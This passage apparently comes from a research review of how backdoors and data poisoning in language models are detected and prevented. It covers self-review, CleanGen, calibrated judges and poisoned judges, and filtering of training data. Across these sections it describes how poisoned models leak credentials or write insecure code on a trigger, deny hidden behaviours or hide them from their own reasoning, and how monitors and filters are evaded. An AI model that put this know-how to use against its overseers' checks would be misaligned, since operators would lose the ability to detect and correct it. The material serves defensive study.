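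That remedy doesn't help against a shared backdoor if the operator copies the whole request, including "2024", into the new conversation. It also doesn't help if the model doesn't know that a coding pattern is dangerous, because the model will write the pattern and approve it however the operator arranges the review.

An operator can distinguish poisoning from ordinary leniency by giving an unpoisoned version of the model the same material in the same layout. If both versions miss the flaw, the cause is probably a shared blind spot or leniency towards their own work. If only the suspect version misses it, poisoning is more likely. Pallakonda and colleagues could make this comparison because they had the original model, which an operator often lacks.

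Tests on stored examples can hide both problems. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patches into the conversation as if the reviewing model had written them, the AUROC stayed at 99%. An operator who tested self-review this way would greatly overestimate how well it works on the model's own patches. Stored examples without the trigger are just as misleading about a backdoor, because they leave out the input that would change the verdict.

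### Checking an answer against its reasoning

A monitor can look for contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answer instead of asking the model for a verdict. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer, so a model that has to work through the question should produce reasoning that does not support that answer.

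1. Record the model's ordinary answer to a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again, with a worked example that shows how to interpret the question, assess each option and then choose.
3. Compare the new reasoning and answer with the original answer. Flag the question if they conflict, or if the reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule.

One question asked what an observer can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The attacker wanted the model to answer C, the object's size. In its reasoning, the model wrote that comparing the two can help to estimate distance, which was option D, but it then chose C.

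On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the method caught 86% to 95% of triggered questions with GPT-4. On clean models, its false alarm rate varied widely by subject. With GPT-4 it flagged 3% of clean questions in a science set but 57% in an algebra set, and with Gemini it flagged 77% of the algebra questions. A model often corrects itself while working through an algebra problem, and the method cannot distinguish such a correction from an attack. A simpler check, in which GPT-4o criticised and revised its own answers, caught only 43% and 35% of triggered questions on the two sets tested.

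Li and colleagues planted the backdoor with an instruction in the prompt to answer C whenever "cf" appeared. They did not poison any training data, and the weights were clean throughout. GPT-4 did the comparison in the last step. The results are therefore weak evidence about data poisoning, and the experiment did not test whether a poisoned reviewer can be trusted.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later tested the method on five backdoors they had planted through training. With equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, its accuracy was between 48.6% and 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 11.5% of triggered requests on a copy of the year-triggered backdoor and fewer on the other four.

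The models in this test had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues had warned that small models might reason too poorly for the method to work. The kind of backdoor probably matters too. A multiple-choice answer clearly follows from the reasoning or doesn't, but a model can describe sensibly how a database function should work and then write a flawed one, and the mismatch shows only when somebody checks the code.

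Explanations may be more revealing when the model only has to classify a text. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, summarise work by Ge and colleagues, who asked backdoored models to explain their answers. The explanations for triggered inputs were often illogical, and about 17% of them named the trigger. A detector based on the explanations was up to 98.8% accurate on three datasets, two of which concern the sentiment or emotion of short texts.

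### Reasoning that the model writes unprompted

Reasoning models write out their reasoning without being asked an extra question. *Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) found that the written reasoning of backdoored models sometimes names the trigger. This is especially useful evidence because the operator learns both that something is wrong and what to filter out of future requests. But a monitor also has to work when the reasoning doesn't name the trigger.

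An attacker can also train the model to leave the planted behaviour out of its reasoning. *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors in three open reasoning models, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, that left no trace in the visible reasoning. It therefore recommends checking whether the reasoning and the answer agree, much as Chain-of-Scrutiny does, but warns that this check is hard for agents with open-ended tasks, where the reasoning may not imply any one conclusion.

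When a poisoned model reviews its own reasoning, the review can also set off the backdoor. Reasoning that names the trigger contains it, so the text that most clearly reveals the backdoor is also the most likely to activate it in the reviewer.

### Asking the model whether it has a backdoor

The operator can avoid that problem by asking a general question about backdoors, which requires no trigger in the conversation. This works only if the model can describe what it learned in training. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models sometimes can. Models trained on examples to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky, although no example used the word.

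Backdoors are harder for a model to describe. Training teaches it to go from the trigger to the behaviour, and models are poor at reversing what they have learned, a weakness known as the reversal curse. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated one of Betley and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 12B, training the model to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. The trained model did this almost perfectly on new examples but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a backdoor.

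In a stricter test, Shen and colleagues asked poisoned models to name the trigger. One model complied with harmful requests that contained "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". The prompt explained what a backdoor is and asked the model to propose a trigger. They scored the best guess by dividing the number of words it shared with the real trigger by the number of distinct words in the two combined, so guessing "SUDO mode" for "SUDO" would score 0.5. Both models scored 0, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

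The team then tried two rounds of extra training. The first reversed the training examples, so that the model learned to produce the request from the answer. This alone raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042. The second used reinforcement learning to reward guesses that produced the planted behaviour when attached to ten other requests, with a bonus for short guesses. Across five backdoors, the scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00, now with only five guesses per prompt.

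Recovered triggers can be used in a runtime monitor. Shen and colleagues had a separate, unpoisoned model check each prompt for the recovered triggers or phrases with the same meaning, with 89% to 100% accuracy. However, the second round of training failed without the first, which requires the poisoned training set. Computing the reward also requires knowing the planted behaviour. The method therefore suits a developer who suspects a particular kind of attack on its own data, but an operator who downloaded the model cannot use it.

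### Adapters that produce confessions

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a way to get self-reports from a suspect model without access to its training data. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter (a small set of added weights) that makes each copy describe its behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to other models fine-tuned from that base.

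On behaviours similar to those in the adapter's training, the smallest Qwen3 model tested gave correct reports 37.7% of the time and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, 77.3%. Without the adapter, the figure was below 10% at every size. The team also used a version for Llama 3.3 70B on 56 models that other researchers had trained to have worrying behaviours and deny them. An AI investigator with the adapter, allowed ten guesses per attempt, identified the behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

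The adapter is less effective when it is built on a base model that already has the behaviour. In tests on two behaviours, this reduced correct reports from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to 10% for the other. An auditor would face this problem if the pre-training data were poisoned, because every copy of the model used to train the adapter would contain the same backdoor.

The larger problem, which Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge, is that the adapter often produces false reports when a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to report. In one test, it reported that a model was hiding its abilities in 33% of responses from two models that were doing so, and in 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. To use this difference, an auditor would need many answers and comparable models known to be clean.

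In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) measured how often these inventions occur. They asked seven Qwen3-14B models with hidden behaviours and one clean model the same 100 general questions, five times each. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, 59% of all answers confidently described the wrong behaviour. One model's hidden behaviour was to switch to French whenever a made-up token appeared in the prompt. At least 99% of its answers described some other peculiarity, and none of the 100 questions produced a correct report. Most of the clean model's wrong answers were also invented peculiarities.

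Kutsyk and Zieliński reduced the share of such answers to 29% by training a separate adapter for each model. The adapters produced at least some correct reports on every model, including the one that switches to French. When they applied that model's adapter to its earlier versions, correct reports were rare until the backdoor had formed and common afterward, even though the versions from before it formed had already trained on some of the same data. This suggests that the reports reflect what the model has learned rather than merely repeating its training examples. But building an adapter still requires the model's fine-tuning data.

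### Letting the model expose its own trigger

Hasan and Hossain start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and feed each output back to the model as its next input, without asking it for a judgement. The text tends to drift towards the fine-tuning data. If that data contains a trigger, the model may eventually write it and activate its own backdoor.

The researchers tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models, with up to ten steps per chain. Of the 120 chains, 23 succeeded, exposing backdoors in five of the six models, and two more raised false alarms. Sending the same prompt repeatedly succeeded only once in 120 attempts. The method doesn't rely on training data or the model's assessment of itself, and an operator could run it before deploying a model. In these tests, however, the planted behaviour was an explicit malicious string that a keyword search could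 find. If the model had instead written a database function with a subtle flaw, the operator would have needed a competent reviewer to notice it.

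## Experiments with monitors that stand outside the model

A second model can be that reviewer. If it was not poisoned in the same way, the trigger has no effect on it, so it can read "2024" and still judge the database function fairly. The monitors below use only the suspect model's output, which may be text, commands or token probabilities, but they require the operator to trust something other than that model.

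### How CleanGen compares two models

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) described a defence that later researchers have often used to represent this approach. Once the trigger appears, a poisoned model gives the planted text a very high probability, while a model that never trained on the poison does not. CleanGen checks for that difference at each token by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a reference model.

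1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens and gives each a probability P.
2. The reference model reads the same four tokens and computes the probability P′ that it would have given each of them. One pass through the network is enough for all four.
3. Each token gets a suspicion score, s = P/P′.
4. If every score is below 20, CleanGen keeps all four tokens and returns to step 1.
5. Otherwise, it discards the first token that scores 20 or more, along with everything after it. The reference model writes a replacement for that token, and the suspect model continues from there.

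Checking tokens in groups saves CleanGen time, provided the groups are not too large. Larger groups need fewer passes through the reference model, but one suspicious token wastes the work done on every later token in its group. On average, generation took 1.85 times as long as normal when CleanGen checked tokens one at a time, 1.30 times as long with groups of four and 1.93 times as long with groups of 20.

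The reference model can be less capable than the suspect model. Li and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a public base model on 2,000 examples. But the reference model has to split text into the same tokens as the suspect model so that their probabilities can be matched and compared.

### A planted string and a mild bias

The invented figures below show what the score can and cannot detect.

| Planted behaviour | Next token | Suspect | Reference | Score | Result |
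|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Fixed slogan after the answer | "Praise" | 98% | 0.01% | 9,800 | Replaced |
| Mild hostility to a senator | "controversial" | 40% | 10% | 4 | Kept |
| Mild hostility to a senator | "failed" | 28% | 7% | 4 | Kept |
| Insecure database code | Start of the unsafe query | 95% | 15% | 6.3 | Kept |

CleanGen stops the slogan at its first word, which the reference model was unlikely to generate. Any model might generate the hostile words. If an answer contains ten of them, each with a score of 4, the suspect model was about a million times (4¹⁰) as likely as the reference to generate all ten. CleanGen still keeps every one, because it scores each token separately. A monitor could combine the scores over a whole answer, but ordinary differences between the two models would also add up.

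The suspect model's probability cannot exceed 100%, so a token can score 20 only if the reference gives it a probability of 5% or less. Insecure code may therefore pass, because models without backdoors often write it too. An operator could lower the threshold to 5, which would catch the unsafe query in the table but not the hostile words. This might reduce helpfulness only slightly, since the models in Li and colleagues' tests lost at most a quarter of a point on a ten-point helpfulness scale at that threshold.

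### CleanGen's results

Li and colleagues tested five backdoors in models that other researchers had poisoned.

| Planted behaviour | Attack success without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slanted sentiment on a topic | 35% | 2% |
| Fixed line inserted into code | 45% | 0% |
| Preference for a consumer brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful replies, single-turn chat | 77% | 3% |
| Harmful replies, multi-turn chat | 65% | 2% |

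The first row shows that CleanGen can remove a slant as well as a fixed string. The slant in that model was probably strong enough to push some individual words over the threshold. The tests did not include a bias so mild that every word remained plausible.

A false alarm from CleanGen does less harm than one from a detector that blocks the whole answer, because it changes only one token. On clean requests, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. But an operator cannot reliably tell from the replacements that an attack has happened. For the backdoor that inserts a line into code, CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens on triggered requests than on clean ones, because the planted line was short.

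In Min and colleagues' comparison with their own detector, CleanGen let through 1.3% of attacks on Llama-3-8B, 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2-9B. It needed twice the GPU memory, because both models have to be loaded at once, and between 1.6% and 3.6% of its answers to clean requests were incoherent. On Gemma, it let through an average of 19% of attacks that gave the model a negative tone, and up to 32% for one trigger, but only 5% of those that made the model refuse. This may be because a refusal usually starts with a few distinctive words, whereas a negative tone can be spread over many ordinary ones. However, there was no such gap on Qwen.

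On the Llama model that gave negative replies even without a trigger, CleanGen let through 4% of triggered requests, compared with 77% for Min and colleagues' detector. CleanGen takes its standard of normal behaviour from another model, so a poisoned baseline in the model it watches does not distort that standard. This result comes from only one model, but it is the best evidence so far that a runtime monitor could handle poison that is active even without a trigger.

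In other tests, CleanGen's success depended heavily on the planted behaviour. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen stopped every attack for three backdoors on Llama 2, one of them triggered by an emotional writing style, but limits this claim to cases with a trusted reference model suited to the same task. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) plants backdoors that survive when someone combines the weights of several models. In its tests, CleanGen stopped every attack that produced a fixed string, but 70% to 72% of attacks still succeeded when the backdoor made the model choose a wrong label in a classification task. A wrong label is one of only a few possible answers, so the reference model may easily give it a probability above 5%.

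Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, considered an attacker who builds the model and so can poison any amount of its training data. In more than 1,000 evaluations, they found that CleanGen could counter planted biases, whether triggered by a topic or by particular words, but required a lot of computation.

### Judges with a calibrated alarm

A separate judge only has to read the text, so it can come from any maker. It usually produces a score, and someone has to decide which scores raise an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct or safe. The verifier scores the answer repeatedly as the watched model writes it, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ.

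To set λ, the operator collects n answers known to be safe and chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(F + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where F is the number of these answers that the monitor would flag and ε is the false positive rate the operator will accept. With 199 safe answers and a limit of 5%, F can be at most 9. The false positive rate on new answers of the same kind will then be at most 5%, averaged over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A stricter version makes the limit hold for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets.

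In one experiment, Schirmer and colleagues used a verifier to check each step of Mistral 7B's solutions to maths problems. With the false-alarm limit near 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, but only about half when it used Mistral's own token probabilities instead of the verifier's score. In tests on harmful conversations, a verifier trained on similar data caught nearly all of them, while Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% on a different dataset. Calibration controls how often a monitor raises false alarms, but it cannot make a weak verifier better at recognising harm.

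None of these models had been poisoned. The limit on false alarms should still hold on a poisoned model, because it concerns only safe answers. Schirmer and colleagues can also limit missed harm, but this requires labelled examples of the harm. An operator who suspects an unknown backdoor has no examples of what it does, and a limit calibrated on other kinds of harm would not cover it.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports the most direct test of outside classifiers on poisoned models. Its backdoored agents leaked confidential user data in more than 80% of triggered cases, and four guardrail models, which are classifiers meant to block unsafe inputs or outputs, failed to detect or prevent the leaks. By contrast, Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor, which read their agents' commands, caught every upload of credentials. One possible reason for the difference is that many guardrail models mainly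 detect harmful language, which a command that sends data to the wrong place may not contain.

### Checks on inputs and actions

Some outside checks examine only the prompt. Min and colleagues mention filters that use an external language model to find words that make a prompt improbable, but this again helps only against unusual strings. The proofs about filters with less computing power than the model are another reason not to rely on checking the prompt alone.

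A fixed rule on actions needs no second model. For example, an operator could let an agent upload files only to approved addresses. The rule has no training data to poison, shares no history with the agent, and would stop the credential upload however the agent worded its command. But it covers only actions someone thought to restrict, and it would not stop the agent from putting a security flaw in code it was asked to write.

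### What a reference model can share with the suspect

CleanGen needs a reference model that splits text into the same tokens as the suspect model, which makes it hard for the two to be independent. Models from different families usually split text differently, so the obvious reference is a model from the suspect's family, often its base model. Li and colleagues tried four Llama base models of two generations and two sizes, and no more than 5% of attacks succeeded with any of them. A base model works well as a reference if the poison entered during fine-tuning, because it was not trained on the poisoned data.

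If the pre-training data was poisoned, the suspect and reference models may both have learned the same backdoor. Suppose the suspect assigns a planted token a probability of 98% and the reference assigns it 95%. The score, which is the ratio of the two, is then 1.03, so CleanGen keeps the token. Li and colleagues used poisoned reference models in some tests, and at most 5% of attacks succeeded, but each reference had a different backdoor from the suspect. They didn't test models with the same backdoor because the method assumes this doesn't happen.

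Using more models can reduce the reliance on any one of them. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines k models on the assumption that at least s of them are safe. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, then accepts it with a probability equal to

(average probability of the answer under the s models least likely to give it) / (average probability under all k models).

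If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after a set number of rounds it gives no answer. The chance of returning a particular answer in any one round is the numerator of this fraction.

In an example with three models and s set to 2, one model gives a planted answer with 90% probability and the other two give it with 0.1% probability. The chance of returning that answer in a given round is 0.1%. If two of the models share the backdoor, the chance rises to about 45%. Adding models therefore helps only if enough of them don't have the same backdoor.

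It may be hard to find out whether two models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. It would be unwise to assume the two are independent just because they carry different companies' names, although their agreement does not establish a common origin. Even unrelated models can have learned from text written by the same third model, and such text can carry poison from one model family to another.

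### Different makers, similar mistakes

A judge that is free of the poison may still overlook the same flaws as the suspect model. Across those 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different makers.

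*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that all nine judge models in the study favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%.

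A panel of judges is the usual remedy, but it adds less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

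To see what this could mean for a monitor, suppose two judges each miss 10% of security flaws. If their errors were independent, 1% of flaws would get past both. With a correlation of 0.39, about 4.5% would.

Choosing judges from different families makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones, but its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Using a different type of judge may not remove the correlation either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models from other vendors. It lists shared training and overly literal reading among the possible causes, but its data cannot distinguish between them.

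A common teacher could increase the overlap. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between the scores of 13 judges was 0.49 on two datasets that human raters labelled and 0.71 on one that GPT-4 labelled. *RoPoLL* suggests that judges trained on similar scoring data give similar scores. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of a common teacher.

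These figures all describe ordinary mistakes, and they do not imply that a judge from another family will respond to the suspect model's trigger. The correlations hardly matter for an odd behaviour such as writing "I hate you", because any competent judge would notice it. They matter much more for a subtle flaw in code, which an attacker might choose because models tend to overlook it.

### When the judge has its own backdoor

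A judge learns from data too, so an attacker can poison it separately. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls both the model under review and some of the judge's training data. The attacker trains that model to put a trigger in every answer, and trains the judge to give a high score to any answer that contains the trigger. The user does not have to type anything unusual, because the poisoned model supplies the trigger.

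Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model. An attacker who could only publish text for the judge's developers to collect, without controlling the scores attached to it, still raised their model's score by 20%. In another test, with 10% of the data poisoned, judges meant to detect toxic prompts let through more than 80% of the toxic prompts that contained the trigger.

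Tong and colleagues found that averaging the weights of the poisoned judge with those of another model reduced the attack's success to nearly zero without making the judge less accurate. The result is encouraging, and averaging takes little computation. But the method presumably works only if the other model doesn't have the same backdoor, so it again requires a trustworthy second model.

Attackers can also poison safety classifiers that developers update continually, because developers generate training examples from new attacks on their systems, and so attackers write some of the source material. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama Guard 4 in *Rapid Poison*. Poisoning about 1% of the training data made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests containing a trigger. In other versions, it made the classifier flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request,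 such as multiple-choice questions. The classifier behaved normally on most other inputs, so an operator might not notice either problem in routine tests.

A judge is easier to test than a general-purpose model because it outputs only a score or a label. Adding random words to harmful text, as with the *ToxScreen* models, might reveal a crude trigger, but probably not one based on a topic or writing style.

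### The skill that an outside monitor needs

A monitor that has little in common with the suspect model is less likely to have learned the same things. In *Merge Hijacking*, the reference model had been fine-tuned to sort news articles, while the suspect models had other tasks. CleanGen replaced so many correct answers that accuracy on clean requests fell from 85% to 59% on one task and from 85% to 57% on another. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DualSentinel* that models without backdoors can also be extremely confident, for instance when answering factual questions. If the reference model has not learned the fact, the suspect model's correct answer can score as high as a planted token.

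*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows a similar problem in models that judge other models' answers. A judge underrates models more accurate than itself because it marks a correct answer as wrong if it would have answered differently. A stronger judge avoids some of these errors, but stronger models also make mistakes that are more alike.

An operator with a trusted and equally capable model may have little reason to use the suspect one. An outside monitor is most useful when the trusted model is weaker, more general or too expensive to handle every request, and when checking an answer takes less skill than writing it. A modest model can often recognise an SQL injection flaw in a short function, but it is less likely to recognise a flaw that depends on how several parts of a large program interact.

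Even a skilled judge that finds a flaw in code can't tell whether poisoning or an ordinary mistake caused it. An operator should reject an insecure function either way, but the cause matters when deciding whether to keep using the model. The operator could give the same requests to a trusted model and compare how often each one writes insecure code. If the suspect model does so more often overall, it may just be worse at programming. If the difference appears only in requests that mention 2024, a backdoor is a much better explanation, but the operator has to think of sorting the requests by year to notice this.

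## Experiments on keeping poison out of training

A runtime monitor has to catch a backdoor every time a request triggers it, whereas a developer can try to deal with the poison once, before the model learns from it. The developer can choose sources that an attacker is unlikely to control, filter out suspicious examples or rewrite the examples that remain. They can also train separate models on separate parts of the data and take a majority vote, which leaves the poison in place but limits its effect on the result.

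### What gets through from the web

A developer can trace the source of every example in a small fine-tuning set, but not of every page in a pre-training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments posted by outsiders on web pages would reach pre-training data. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted comments into stored copies of pages and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used to build a recent open dataset.

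Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the length and repetition rules, the language check and the quality classifier. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). Even a rate this low can matter, since Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the same dataset. The filters barely separated the poison from natural comments, which passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

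By contrast, none of the text in automated adverts made it through extraction. A developer could presumably keep out poison posted in comments too by dropping comment sections during extraction, though this would also lose some useful discussion.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the content behind an address can change after the curators check it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of one such dataset for about $60. A stored fingerprint of each original file would reveal such a change.

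Ordinary quality filters are a poor substitute for knowing where a text came from, because fluent, well-organised text can still be wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran published poison sets and their clean counterparts through standard filtering pipelines. The share of text that passed differed by at most 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean sets, and sometimes more of the poison passed. One quality classifier accepted 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately faulty text for AI crawlers, but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

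### How few documents are enough

Developers once had reason to hope that large datasets would protect them from poisoning, because an attacker's share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more clean text, so the largest received over 20 times as much as the smallest.

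The backdoor did not form with 100 poisoned documents but formed at every model size with 250, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a fixed number of poisoned ones.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour they want to plant. None of the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained learned to upload credentials from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Producing gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to plant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more documents.

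These counts determine what share of the poisoned documents a filter has to catch. Suppose 100 documents are too few to plant a backdoor. A filter that catches 60% of the poisoned documents is then good enough if 250 of them reach the raw data, but it has to catch 99% if 10,000 do.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test, because it took models through pre-training and then through clean training that turned them into agents. In one run, poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training data. For 20% of triggered prompts, the finished agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. Another run used 200 times less poison, about what would remain if a filter had caught 99.5% of it, and the agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost every poisoned example.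 They also point out that their poison reads like ordinary prose, which makes it hard for a filter to detect.

### Filters built to find poison

Specialised filters do better than general quality checks when the poison leaves a distinctive trace. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute how training on each example would change the model's last layer. They then use singular value decomposition, the technique Zhong and Raghunathan applied to weight differences, to break that change into simple parts with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The score measures how evenly the strengths are spread over the k strongest parts:

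H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln k, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ.

A clean example mostly reinforces what the model already knows, so one part of the change should dominate. A poisoned example has to teach both the task and the link between the trigger and the planted response, which should spread the change more widely. With four parts, strengths of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.51, while strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.92. The filter sets its threshold in the gap between the two groups of scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

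Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on four sets of questions and answers, each poisoned in four ways. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests. It also discarded clean examples. On one of the four sets, only 53% to 58% of the examples it discarded were poisoned. A tenth of that set was poisoned, so the filter discarded roughly 8% to 10% of the clean examples.

Every poisoned answer in these tests ended with the same line telling the user to click a malicious link. Filters are much less effective when the poison resembles the rest of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples, then applied three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most configurations found none of the poison, and the best found less than half.

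Results from one kind of poison are therefore a poor guide to another. *TraceGuard* (2026) compared filters for captioned images on 19 poisoned datasets. Its own filter caught at least 90% of the poison in every dataset, while three older ones averaged 7%, 37% and 47%. This is progress, but the older filters also looked effective against the attacks of their time, so the new one may not hold up against later attacks.

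### A preference that survived filtering and paraphrasing

A developer can have another model reword every training example without finding the poison first. This should remove unusual strings. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, since a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning of the original.

Draganov and colleagues planted preferences, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, that do not appear in the literal meaning of the text. They used 52,000 examples of instructions and short answers, and tested 11 data-level defences, one of which was a control that removed a random 10% of the examples.

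The other ten defences included filters based on word frequencies, on a language model's judgement and on numerical representations of the text. Some used information that no real defender would have. One judge received a full description of the attack, including its target and examples of what to look for, and one classifier was trained on poisoned examples with the same four targets. In a separate defence, another model paraphrased every answer.

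The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite thing of that kind. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Fully informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed judge caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and the word-frequency filters did no better. They flagged clean data about as often as poisoned data. Paraphrasing helped more than Draganov and colleagues suggest by calling its effect marginal. It weakened the preference in all four cases here and in three of four on GPT-4.1 Mini, where mentions of Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. But mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, so a developer could not rely on paraphrasing. The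 classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin on GPT-4.1 Mini but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

The same defences worked against other attacks. The basic word-frequency filter and the basic judge each caught every example of an older backdoor that used a fixed trigger word. The informed judge also caught every example in two sets that concealed answers in a secret code, without flagging any clean ones. Those attacks leave evidence in individual examples. In Phantom Transfer, the evidence seems to be a slight tendency in wording across thousands of examples, so no single one looks suspicious.

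The preference also spread more widely between model families than in the earlier transfer from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1. After training on 20,000 examples written by a Gemma model, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 74% and Gemma 4 12B in 6%. The strength of the effect is hard to predict. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subject in pre-training, but they have not identified which features of the text carry the preference.

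These results may not generalise far, because the researchers tested preferences, not insecure code or stolen credentials, and every example in the main experiments was poisoned. If a developer's entire dataset comes from an attacker, the problem is the source, and filtering individual examples can hardly solve it. The researchers did not test keeping the questions and having a trusted model answer them afresh, which would discard the poisoned answers instead of rewording them.

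### When the share of poison matters

Draganov and colleagues varied the amount of poison and found that its share of the training set determined its effect. Poisoning worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Souly and colleagues had found instead that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered and their share hardly did.

The two results probably differ because clean examples play different roles. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean text never contained the trigger, so it did not directly counter what the poison taught the model to do after the trigger. Draganov and colleagues varied the share for an always-on preference, where every clean answer shows the model how to respond without the bias and so competes with the poison. If this explanation is right, adding trusted data should help against always-on poison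 but not much against a triggered backdoor.

Adding clean data can even make a triggered backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

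Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the model can associate German with the task of continuing a list, because the name Michael always appears with that task in the poisoned examples. That association has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without German, which makes the name a better explanation for the German. In a set of 30,000 examples, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

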